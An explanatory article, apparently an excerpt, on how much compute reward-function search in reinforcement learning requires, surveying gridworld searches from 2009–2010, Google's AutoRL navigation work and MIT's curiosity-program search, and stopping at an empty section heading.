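# The compute cost of reward search that trains an agent for every candidate reward, and how far it can scale

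## How searching for a reward multiplies the cost of training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number after each action from a rule called the reward function, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Usually a person writes the reward function by hand, trains an agent on it, looks at what the agent learned, and rewrites the function. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal.

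Reward search automates this loop. An algorithm proposes a reward function, trains an agent on it, scores the agent, and revises the proposal. Each reward function needs its own training run, so a search that tries eighty uses about eighty times as much compute as training once. Whether that is feasible depends on how much compute a single run takes.

### Policies, steps and training runs

An agent acts in an environment, such as a physics simulator, a game or a set of mathematics problems. At each environment step, the environment is in some state (say, the position of a robot's arm and of the cup in front of it). The agent picks an action, the state changes, partly by chance, and the reward function scores what happened with a number, the reward. The agent picks actions using its policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in each state. In most current systems the policy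 is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reward design, defines in the standard way:

> J = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over chance in the environment and in the policy's choices. The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The rewards are the only part of the formula that refers to the task, so if the reward function gives points for touching the cup and none for lifting it, the algorithm will look for policies that touch the cup.

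A training run starts from a policy, usually a random one, and alternates between gathering experience and updating the policy's weights until it reaches a fixed limit. The random starting condition is called the run's seed. Two runs with the same reward but different seeds produce different policies, sometimes very different ones.

Researchers measure the resources a run uses in three units. Environment steps measure the agent's experience. A GPU-hour is one hour of computation on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most neural-network training. FLOP (floating-point operations) measure the amount of arithmetic, and they are the usual unit for large language models because the count does not depend on the chip.

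The machine time needed for each environment step depends on the simulator. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares reward search methods on simulated robots, reports total GPU time for two simulators, with one Nvidia H200 GPU for each training run. A run lasted 20 million steps in Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient, and 1 million in HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls. Dividing total GPU time by the number of runs gives roughly 11 minutes for an Assistax run and 35 minutes for a HumanoidBench run, so the Assistax run took about a third of the time despite having twenty times as many steps. Environment steps are therefore a fair way to compare searches within one simulator, but are poorly suited to broader comparisons.

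### The reward and the task score

The designer of an agent wants a task done and does not care how much reward the agent collects along the way. The designer judges the trained policy by its task score. The early literature calls this score fitness, a term from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). The paper first set out the distinction between fitness and reward in the form that later work uses.

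*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that should pick up a cube and hold it at a given height for two seconds. The task score is the share of attempts that end in a successful hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give a score of 0.8. The reward might be a sum of three terms, one for moving the gripper towards the cube, one for lifting it and one for holding it.

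Training on the task score alone gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from, because an untrained arm almost never holds a cube for two seconds and so nearly every reward is zero. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) tried this in *Beyond Scripted Search* on ten simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands. Agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. Under the same training settings, agents trained with rewards found by six different search methods averaged between 64% and 92%, depending on the method. Each of these higher figures is inflated because it is the best of up to 128 tries, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

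The task score can come from outside the simulator. *REvolve* (2024), which searches for driving rewards, uses people's evaluations of the trained policies. *RDA* (2026) scores how well the agent's behaviour matches a text or video instruction. The choice of score affects how much work the search takes, since people or software must judge every candidate.

### The reward design problem

With reward and task score apart, finding a reward becomes an optimisation problem, which the literature calls the reward design problem:

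> R* = argmax over R of E[ F( A(R) ) ]

The formula reads from the inside out. R is a candidate reward function that the search proposes. A is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward and returns a trained policy. F scores that policy on the task. E averages the score over the randomness in training, and argmax picks the candidate with the highest average. Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe this structure in *Strong Mitigation* as a search for good policies nested within a search for good reward. An inner run trains a policy on one candidate, and the outer loop proposes, scores and revises candidates.

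Some papers leave out the expectation. Li and colleagues, for example, write the objective as F(A(R)), as if each reward had one score. But a single inner run gives only one sample from a range of possible scores, so a search that trains each candidate once can pick a candidate that scored well by chance over a better one.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) writes the learning algorithm A with explicit inputs for the dynamics of the environment, the number of training iterations and the initial conditions. R* is therefore the best reward for a particular learner, trained for a particular length of time from a particular start. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward may perform very differently when only the optimiser's settings change. Searching with small, briefly trained agents saves money, but it selects a reward for those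 agents, and that reward is useful only if it also does well when a large agent is trained for longer.

Reward search takes so much compute because F(A(R)) has no formula. A(R) is the product of a long series of weight updates, and each update depends on the experience the current policy gathered, so one normally has to run the whole series to find out where it ends. One exception is the kind of agent that Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, which plans a few moves ahead with a model of its environment. The designer can calculate how a small change in the reward changes such an agent's choices, because the designer knows how the agent turns reward into action. A search that treats training as a black box lacks that knowledge and can't do the calculation.

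*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has three results, all from simulated robots, that bear on whether a good judge could tell from the code which rewards are worth training on.

- A language model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task. All eight passed the checks for working code. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.
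- The researchers measured how far the best reward of each search round lay from the reward that ships with the benchmark. That distance had almost no relation to the task score: the pooled rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks.
- In part of the work they screened candidates before training, by checking that each reward gave more to a scripted expert than to a policy acting at random. The screen rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

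The last result shows only that this screen was too lenient to separate the candidates, and a stricter one might do better. Another idea is to fit a statistical model that predicts scores from rewards. Li and colleagues object that the model would need many scored rewards, and scoring each one requires a full training run, which is what the model was supposed to avoid.

### The cost of a search

If every candidate needs training, the bill is mostly multiplication:

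> search cost = N × S × c + cost of proposing + cost of scoring

N is the number of candidates, S the number of seeds per candidate, and c the compute used by one inner run. One search by Ma and colleagues tries 16 candidates in each of five rounds, so N is 80. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), which searches for rewards to train language models, tested 4, 6 and 8 candidates per round over seven rounds, so each search trained 28, 42 or 56 policies. S is often 1, because total compute grows in proportion to it. Li and colleagues trained every candidate with one seed and ran five more seeds only for the winners.

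The other two terms, writing rewards and scoring the trained policies, are usually small. Li and colleagues state that policy training takes much more compute than any other step in the loop, and their figures make this plausible. Their own method uses a language model most heavily of the six they compared. For each candidate, the model reads about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes about 22,000, against fewer than 4,000 each way for their version of Ma and colleagues' method. Those counts are averages over the ten robot-hand tasks, where training on one candidate took an average of 23 to 134 minutes, depending on the task. Writing a reward takes no more compute for a larger agent, so its share shrinks as inner runs grow. Scoring does take more, since the policy has to act before anyone can judge it, but a few test episodes use little compute next to millions of training steps. When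 people do the judging, their hours do not appear in a count of GPU-hours, and they could well be the larger expense if inner runs are short.

The cost ratio lets us compare searches of very different sizes. It is the total compute of the search divided by the compute of one full run, which is the single training run the designer would need without a search, at the length and model size intended for the final policy. If proposing and scoring take negligible compute, the ratio is N × S when every inner run is a full run, and N × S × f when each inner run uses a fraction f of a full run's compute. For example, eighty candidates with one seed each, at a tenth of the compute of a full run, give a ratio of 8. The designer then still has to train the final policy on the winning reward, so the whole project uses the compute of nine full runs.

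### Total compute and elapsed time

Total compute is the sum of the work all the machines do, and elapsed time is how long the designer waits. Adding machines shortens the elapsed time but doesn't change the total compute.

On a single GPU, the hours a search takes equal the GPU-hours it uses. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a search over 50 candidate rewards in five rounds, at 40 to 50 minutes per candidate, which took about 40 hours on one GPU and therefore used about 40 GPU-hours. With ten GPUs training each round's ten candidates in parallel, the same search would finish in about four hours but still use about 40 GPU-hours.

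However many GPUs are free, a reward search takes at least the number of rounds times the length of an inner training run, because the outer loop needs the scores from one round before it can propose the next. Proposing every candidate at once would remove this limit, but then the search could not use one candidate's results to choose another.

A search might test 80 candidate rewards in five rounds of 16, with one seed and one full training run per candidate. If each run takes 1 GPU-hour, the search takes 80 GPU-hours, which is a little over three days on one GPU or five hours on sixteen. If each run takes 100,000 GPU-hours, the search takes 8 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would finish each run in 100 hours and all 80, one after another, in about eleven months. With 16,000 GPUs, the designer could train a whole round at once and finish the search in three weeks, but it would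 still take 8 million GPU-hours. Using three seeds per candidate would triple the two totals to 240 GPU-hours and 24 million GPU-hours.

Both the small search and the large one use 80 times the compute of a single training run, or 240 times with three seeds. A laboratory that can pay for one run of 1 GPU-hour can almost certainly pay for 80. But if its largest training run uses its whole budget, it cannot pay for a search at that scale unless the ratio falls.

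The formula gives three ways to reduce the total compute. A search can try fewer candidates, which works if the proposals are good enough that a winner turns up early. It can use less compute for each inner run, with a smaller model, an easier task or less training, but the candidates may then rank differently in the full run. Or it can have many candidates share one training run, so that each new candidate no longer adds a whole run.

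## Gridworld searches of 2009 and 2010

In 2009, Singh and colleagues listed 3,240 reward functions and trained agents from scratch on every one. They could do this without methods for saving compute because their agents moved around a grid of 36 squares and learned by filling in a small table. They wanted to know where the rewards that drive animals come from, and they left efficient search to future work. Trying every reward function had one advantage over later methods that used less compute, because it produced a score for each one, including the bad ones.

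### The hungry-thirsty grid

Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms of nine squares each. At the start of an agent's life, food appears in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Fitness, the task score, is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but the agent has to drink to keep being able to eat.

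The agents learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Here the state is the agent's position plus whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 144 states and, with six actions, 864 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

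> Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it acts at random with a small probability ε. A life lasts 75,000 steps, and the agent learns throughout.

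A candidate reward can depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. A coarse choice of values for these numbers gives the 3,240 candidates.

### Counting the steps

Running one 75,000-step life for each of the 3,240 rewards would take 243 million environment steps. The real total was higher, because Singh and colleagues averaged each reward's results over several lives with food and water in different corners. They also repeated this for several settings of α and ε, and scored each reward by its best setting. The paper doesn't report how many lives or settings they used.

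In a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put two food boxes in the corners of the same grid and tested 54,000 rewards, averaging over 200 sampled environments. They ran the search twice, once with food in the boxes throughout a life of 10,000 steps and once with food only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps.

| Search | Rewards | Lives per reward | Steps per life | Total steps for each learner setting |
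| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry-thirsty | 3,240 | not stated | 75,000 | at least 243 million |
| Boxes, food throughout | 54,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 108 billion |
| Boxes, food in second half | 54,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 216 billion |

If one life counts as a full run, each boxes search has a cost ratio of 10.8 million, compared with 80 for a search by Ma and colleagues. The work was feasible because each step requires only a table lookup and a change to one entry, with no physics or neural network. Compiled code on a single processor core should manage a million steps per second today. At that rate, the two boxes searches together would take about 90 hours for each learner setting.

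The totals leave out Singh and colleagues' earlier runs of various rewards in the boxes grid, which nobody counted but which guided their choice of values to try. They needed guidance because a boxes reward has seven numbers, and 54,000 candidates allow fewer than five values for each. Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as the reward gets more detailed. If the hungry-thirsty reward also depended on the agent's position, it would have 144 numbers, and even two choices for each would give about 2 × 10⁴³ candidates.

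### Why the best reward differs from the task score

The searches use a definition that later papers call the optimal reward framework. It has the same form as the reward design problem above, but F scores the agent's entire life in each environment and not just the trained policy, so steps taken early in learning count as much as later ones. The candidates include rewards that copy fitness, so the best reward must score at least as well as they do, and the experiments tested whether any candidate would score higher.

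Many rewards beat the best reward that copied fitness, and they stayed ahead throughout the 75,000 steps. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive values whenever the agent was not hungry. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, although fitness does not directly depend on thirst. Every reward that beat the best copy of fitness penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far more of the time, but it then ate too little.

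Q-learning can in principle learn the value of water even when only eating is rewarded, because its update formula passes value back from each state to the one before it. But this takes many visits, while a thirst penalty gives the agent a signal straight away.

The results also exposed a weakness in the learner, which did very badly with rewards that were positive for eating and zero for everything else. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the values in its table start close to zero. If ordinary steps carry a small negative reward, the values of actions the agent has tried drop below zero and untried actions look better, so the agent explores. A reward of zero doesn't encourage exploration in this way.

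So the best reward compensates for this learner's weaknesses. Singh and colleagues note that the simple reward for eating would lead to the policy with the highest fitness if the agent had a long enough life in an unchanging world and a learning algorithm sure to converge. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent that fully understood the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants, while one without that understanding gains from also valuing intermediate things such as eating.

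Shaping rewards, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, partly avoid this dependence. They are added to a reward to speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal, so a stronger learner would still aim at the original task. Singh and colleagues object that this property does little for an agent that can never reach the optimal policy, because such an agent needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour.

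### How the best reward changes with the learner

In the boxes grid, an agent can eat only in the single step when a box is half-open, before the food escapes. The best reward differed between the two conditions:

| State | Food throughout, 10,000 steps | Food in second half, 20,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
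| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both rewards favour opening boxes, but the first gives a bonus for it, while the second only penalises it less than other hungry states. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of lifetime, because the timing of the food also changed. Singh and colleagues also did not test each reward in the other condition to see how much fitness it would lose. With 54,000 candidates, some of the differences may be due to chance.

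There is better evidence for the effect of an agent's abilities. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues used a grid of nine squares with three corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor, and the agent cannot see it until it stands on the same square. The agent plans ahead with a model that it learns, but the model treats the current observation as all there is to know, so it predicts worms where the agent has found them before. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because most of them got stuck. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward, which led to 408.7 worms, was a weighted sum of two terms:

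> reward = 0.147 × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. The bonus suits an agent that would otherwise stop exploring. An agent with a good memory and an accurate model would need it much less, and if it maximised this reward well, it might pass up worms for novelty. The experiment did not include such an agent.

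Sorg and colleagues used the same corridors, but with the worm in view, and varied only the agents' planning depth, from zero to six steps. Food was never more than six steps away, so an agent that planned six steps ahead could always find a way to reach it and gained nothing from a changed reward. The shallower planners did significantly better with an altered reward than with the reward for eating alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already claimed more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed rewards make up for an agent's limits.

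A search with weak or short-lived agents may therefore pick the reward that best corrects a weakness the final agent will not have. That correction would be useless to the final agent or even pull it away from the task. The gridworld papers show that the advantage of a special reward depends on the learner. They include no test of a weak learner's winning reward on a strong learner, so how much such a transfer would reduce performance remains unknown from these papers.

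### Evolving reward programs

Genetic programming replaces the fixed list of candidates with a population of small programs, each of which computes a reward from features of the agent's state. The algorithm trains agents on every program, keeps the programs that led to high fitness, and creates the next generation by randomly changing part of a program or combining parts of two. Every program still needs its own inner runs, and a population of 100 would reach the 3,240 candidates of the exhaustive search after about 32 generations.

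Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards in the hungry-thirsty grid with PushGP, a system that can in principle search over all computable functions. Given only hunger and thirst, the same information the exhaustive search used, PushGP evolved a reward that beat the exhaustive search's best. Niekum attributes this to finer values, since a program is not limited to a coarse list of numbers. When the programs could also use the agent's two position coordinates, the search improved more slowly for about the first ten generations, then overtook the simpler search and ended with a slightly better reward.

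Niekum also added two or four useless variables, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and these slowed evolution's progress relatively little. This is an advantage over exhaustive search, where each added variable would multiply the number of candidates. It is less clear whether evolution also used less compute than trying all 3,240 rewards, because Niekum plots progress by generation without giving the number of programs in each.

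*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), the longer paper, suggests that such a search might be particularly useful in varied environments, in environments that change over time, and for agents with short lives. W. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the gain looks slight when the environment stays the same and larger when it changes or when agents are short-lived. This fits the account above, since an agent with little time to learn has the most to gain from a reward that makes up for its slow learning.

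### Changing the reward during a single life

Gradient methods avoid testing candidate rewards one by one by changing the numbers in a reward in the direction that should raise the task score. In a technical report, Barto (2010) computed this direction from a trajectory of the agent's experience, updated the reward, and repeated the process with a new trajectory each time. Starting from a random reward, the method found high-performing rewards in three gridworlds, including hungry-thirsty and boxes.

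Sorg and colleagues went further and improved the reward while the agent was living its only life. They believed theirs was the first algorithm to do so. The method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design, works for agents that decide by planning. Before each action, the agent scores its options by looking d steps ahead:

> Q(o, a, d) = R(o, a) + γ · Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max Q(o′, b, d − 1)

Here o is the agent's current observation, T is its model's probability of observing o′ next, and the sum runs over all possible next observations. At depth zero the score is the reward R(o, a), which depends on a list θ of adjustable numbers. The agent then chooses an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

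The algorithm works out the effect of θ on each action's probability by a computation that closely resembles planning itself, and it keeps a fading record z of these effects for recent actions. After each step it updates the reward:

> θ ← θ + α · r · z

In this update, r is the designer's own reward, such as 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. When the agent eats a worm, θ shifts so that the actions leading up to it become more likely in the same situations. The agent uses the new reward in its next plan, without retraining. In the corridor grid, one version of the reward had 135 parameters, one for each pair of observation and action, and the agents approached the best possible performance within a life of 5,000 steps.

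Sorg and colleagues still had to repeat runs to tune the step size α and the rate at which z fades. They tuned both separately for each planning depth, trying six values for the fading rate alone, and every combination required separate agent lifetimes. Unlike in an exhaustive search, the number of combinations does not grow with the number of values in the reward. The algorithm is guaranteed only to settle at a point that is typically a local optimum, where no small change to the reward helps, and the proof assumes that the agent's model stays fixed.

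The model need not be accurate. When Sorg and colleagues gave agents a map that left out the walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, but the agents eventually performed as well as possible. The reward compensated for the errors in the map, so it was fitted to an agent with that particular map.

When an agent has no planner, as in Q-learning or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, computing the gradient requires tracking the reward's effect through many subsequent updates. Later methods for deep networks do this over short stretches of training.

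## Google's robot navigation search and the search for curiosity programs, 2018 to 2020

When the agent is a neural network, one inner run can take hours, so trying 54,000 rewards in 200 environments each is impractical. Researchers at Google trained 1,000 robot navigation agents at full length. A group at MIT instead scored 26,000 reward programs on a small, quick task and tried only the best on harder ones. The MIT search is an early example of using proxy runs, which are inner runs designed to use less compute than a full run.

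### Tuning the weights of a navigation reward

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to navigate office buildings. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner and sets its speed and turning rate five times a second. It has two tasks, driving to a nearby point and following a path. The task score is how often it arrives for the first, and the share of waypoints it reaches for the second.

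The researchers wrote the terms of the reward themselves. The search set the weights of the terms and a few other values, such as the spacing between waypoints and how close the robot must come for a waypoint to count as reached. Path following worked well only after the researchers included those two distances in the search. The reward for driving to a point has six terms:

> reward = w₁ · 1 + w₂ · (−distance to goal) + w₃ · (1 if colliding) + w₄ · (−turning speed) + w₅ · (distance to nearest obstacle) + w₆ · (1 if at the goal)

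The AutoRL method sets the weights and the other values with a black-box optimiser, which needs only the settings tried so far and their task scores. The optimiser here was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the settings that scored well. An exhaustive search with only five values per weight would need 15,625 agents.

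For driving to a point, the search produced a reward with a bonus of 16.08 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.45 for every step and a penalty of only 0.12 for a collision. A person would probably not have set the collision penalty below the penalty for a single step, but the robot also gets reward for keeping its distance from obstacles. For path following, the collision penalty was 34.16. The optimiser can find odd combinations like these only among the terms that the designer included.

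AutoRL searches in two phases because the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of values to tune. The first phase searches for reward weights with the size of the neural networks fixed. The second keeps the best reward from the first and searches for better network sizes, scoring each agent by how much of that reward it collects. The final agent therefore has a different network from the agents used to select its reward. Chiang and colleagues don't report whether a new reward search with the final network would have found the same weights.

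### The compute for 1,000 agents

Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours. *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Faust and Francis, 2019) gives the total as 5 billion steps, or 32 years of training. That is how long a robot would take to make 5 billion decisions at five per second. The computation took about 12,000 machine-hours, or 16 months on a single machine.

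Ten batches of 12 hours should take five days, but Chiang and colleagues write that training 1,000 agents took 12 days. Each phase may have trained 1,000 agents, which would bring the expected total to ten days. In that case, the reward search used 1,000 times the compute of training one agent, and the two phases together used 2,000 times. If the 1,000 agents cover both phases, the multiple for the reward search alone is lower. Either way, each agent was trained in full, so the search avoided the ranking errors that shortened training can cause. Luck could still affect the results, because each candidate got only one run and the learning algorithm, DDPG, is unstable.

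The searched agents did better than agents without the search, but by much less in new buildings than in training:

| Task | Measure | With search | Without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path following | Task score in training | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Path following | Success in new buildings | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Driving to a point | Task score in training | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Driving to a point | Success in new buildings | 89% | 86.5% |

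The hand-tuned agents alternated between driving forwards and backwards, so they took longer routes. Test episodes allowed more time than training episodes, which may be why the gap narrowed. For driving to a point, the remaining gap of 2.5 percentage points could be due to chance. The searched agents had a clearer advantage in smoothness and coping with sensor noise. The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are relative improvements over navigation methods that involve no learning. All these comparisons combine the effects of the new reward and the new network.

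### Tuning rewards or tuning hyperparameters

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) compared reward search with tuning the learning algorithm's own settings (hyperparameters), such as the learning rate and the discount factor, using the same amount of compute for each. They tested four simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel and a humanoid that has to stand up. They used two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and trained up to 1,000 agents per search on 100 machines.

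| Search | Steps per agent | Steps for 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four bodies, SAC | 2 million | 2 billion |
| Ant and walker, PPO | 19.8 million | 19.8 billion |
| Both humanoid tasks, PPO | 158.4 million | 158.4 billion |

Each full search again uses up to 1,000 times as much compute as one training run, so with 100 machines it takes up to about ten times as long as one run. The largest searches used more than the 108 billion steps of the first boxes search, and each step now needed a physics simulation.

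The candidate rewards changed the weights on the terms of the benchmark's standard reward, which were progress, effort, staying alive and, except for the walker, impact. This time the optimiser fitted a statistical model to the scores so far and used it to choose the next weights. When the task score was distance travelled or height reached, reward tuning beat hyperparameter tuning on all four bodies with SAC, and on the walker and the travelling humanoid with PPO. The gain was 489% for the travelling humanoid with SAC but relatively small for the simpler bodies. Both kinds of tuning beat the hand-tuned settings.

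The two results are each the best of many runs, so luck should have raised both. The reward search had an easier job, though, because it tuned only three or four numbers, while the hyperparameter search tuned seven for SAC and eleven for PPO. A thousand trials cover a four-dimensional space much more densely than an eleven-dimensional one. Faust and colleagues call for a more in-depth analysis before concluding that tuning rewards is the better use of a limited budget.

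Hyperparameters and rewards may also need to be tuned together. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) examines this approach and describes complex dependencies between the two in a simulated moon landing. Faust and colleagues kept the default hyperparameters while they tuned rewards, so the weights they found may be the best only for those defaults.

Two of their observations matter for searches that try to use less compute. First, agents trained on some of the winning rewards learned more slowly than the others and reached their best performance only very late in training. A search that stopped every run halfway could have discarded those rewards. Second, the task score has to separate bad candidates from slightly better ones. Few of the agents learning to stand reached the 1.4 metres that counts as standing, so a pass-or-fail score would have treated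 an agent that sat up the same as one that never moved. Scoring agents by the height they reached let the optimiser distinguish between them, although none of the policies selected this way fully stood.

### A language for curiosity programs

*Evolving Rewards* still used a full training run for almost every point of comparison. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, calls scalability a severe challenge for long tasks and recommends approximate evaluations that need less compute, early stopping, and reuse of information between trials. Alet, Schneider and colleagues had already combined all three in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020).

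They searched for curiosity rewards, which encourage an agent to explore, as the novelty bonus did in the worm corridors. Each candidate is a small program that takes the old state, the action and the new state at every step and returns a number. According to MIT News' *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms*, there are nearly three dozen building blocks, and a program can use up to seven. They include arithmetic, stores of recent inputs, nearest-neighbour lookups and neural networks that keep learning while the agent acts.

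Random network distillation, a published method, is an example of a program that the language can express. It feeds the new state to two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy the first one's output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs. It is high in unfamiliar places, where the copy is poor, and shrinks as the agent revisits them and the copy improves.

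The language adapts each network to the kind of input it receives, so one program can run on pictures of a grid or on the joint positions of a robot. Alet and colleagues could therefore search in an environment that takes little compute and use the resulting program in one that takes much more. This would not work with a gridworld reward made of four numbers for hunger and thirst, which has no meaning outside its own environment.

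### From 52,000 programs to 16

Two checks removed programs before any training. One ran pairs of programs on the same made-up data and discarded one of the two if their outputs were identical. The other discarded programs whose networks could meet their learning target while ignoring the input. About 52,000 programs remained. Alet and colleagues estimated that testing tens of thousands of programs in the environments that needed the most compute would take decades of GPU time.

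The low-compute environment was a room on a grid, which the agent saw as an image. An agent had 2,500 steps, and its task score was the number of different squares it visited. Alet and colleagues saved further compute in two ways.

The first was a predictor that estimated a program's score by averaging the scores of the ten tested programs most similar to it in how often they used each operation. Nine times out of ten, the search tried the program with the best predicted score, and otherwise it picked one at random. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.54, but on earlier results the predictor still found 88% of the top 1% of programs after half of all the programs had been tested, whereas a random order would have found 50%. The search therefore stopped after 26,000 programs. Li and colleagues object that such a predictor needs many scored rewards, but this matters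 less when each score takes so little compute.

The second was to stop weak runs early. After each episode, the search compared a program with the best 625 so far on the same machine:

> stop if m ≤ M − 2·σ_top − σ

Here m is the program's average score up to that step, and M is the average of the best 625 at the same step. σ_top is the spread among those 625, and σ is the spread among the program's own trials. Subtracting both spreads protects a program that is only slightly behind or had one unlucky trial. A program that starts slowly and finishes well could still fail the test, and some of Faust and colleagues' winning rewards might have failed it for this reason.

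The grid search took ten hours on 32 GPUs (about 13 GPU-days), or roughly 44 seconds of GPU time per program. About 0.5% of the programs were significantly better than the rest. Thirteen of the top 16 were versions of one idea, which Alet and colleagues named FAST. In FAST, a network learns to predict the agent's action from the state, and the reward is the change in its prediction between one state and the next. The other three top programs were versions of a more complicated program that took the researchers some time to understand.

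### Testing the winners in other environments

Alet and colleagues tested the 2,000 best grid programs on two harder tasks, landing a simulated moon lander and swinging up a two-jointed arm called acrobot. These runs lasted 37,500 and 50,000 steps, or 15 and 20 times as long as the grid runs. The paper describes the correlation with grid scores as good but gives no coefficient, so it is unclear how closely the rankings agree. More than 90% of the programs that did significantly well on the grid also did well on each harder task.

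That is encouraging evidence that the grid can pick out programs that work elsewhere. Only the top 2,000 programs went further, so there is little evidence about the rest, and Alet and colleagues accept that they may have lost some that would do well in complex environments. The harder tasks also had only two trials per program. Runs on acrobot tended to end at one of two performance levels, so two trials can easily misplace a program in the ranking.

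Moving from the grid to these tasks also required a change to the reward. Schneider, Alet and colleagues, in *Effective, interpretable algorithms for curiosity automatically discovered by evolutionary search*, report that curiosity alone performed very poorly on both. Reaching the goal ends the episode and with it the supply of curiosity reward, so the agent learns to avoid the goal. Exploration was the whole task on the grid, and the problem could not appear there. A separate search over 2,500 formulas found a way to mix the two rewards:

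> reward = [ (1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r ] / (1 + i)

In this formula, i is the curiosity reward, r is the task's own reward, t is the current step and T is the length of training. When i is small, the formula shifts from curiosity towards the task as training goes on. Alet and colleagues chose the formula using the moon lander task, so the only tasks not used in any part of the search were acrobot and two later ones, a simulated ant and a one-legged hopper.

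The ant and hopper runs lasted 500,000 steps, 200 times as long as the grid runs. The 16 best grid programs clearly beat constant and random rewards, and they were statistically equivalent to three published curiosity methods:

| Reward | Ant | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

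The ranges are one standard deviation around each group's average. Alet and colleagues did not run programs with middling grid results on the ant or hopper, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the grid's ranking and how much from using any sensible curiosity reward. All the environments used the same learning algorithm, PPO. The experiment therefore tests an easier task and shorter training, but not what happens when a reward found with a weaker learner is used to train a stronger one.

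### The cost ratio of the curiosity search

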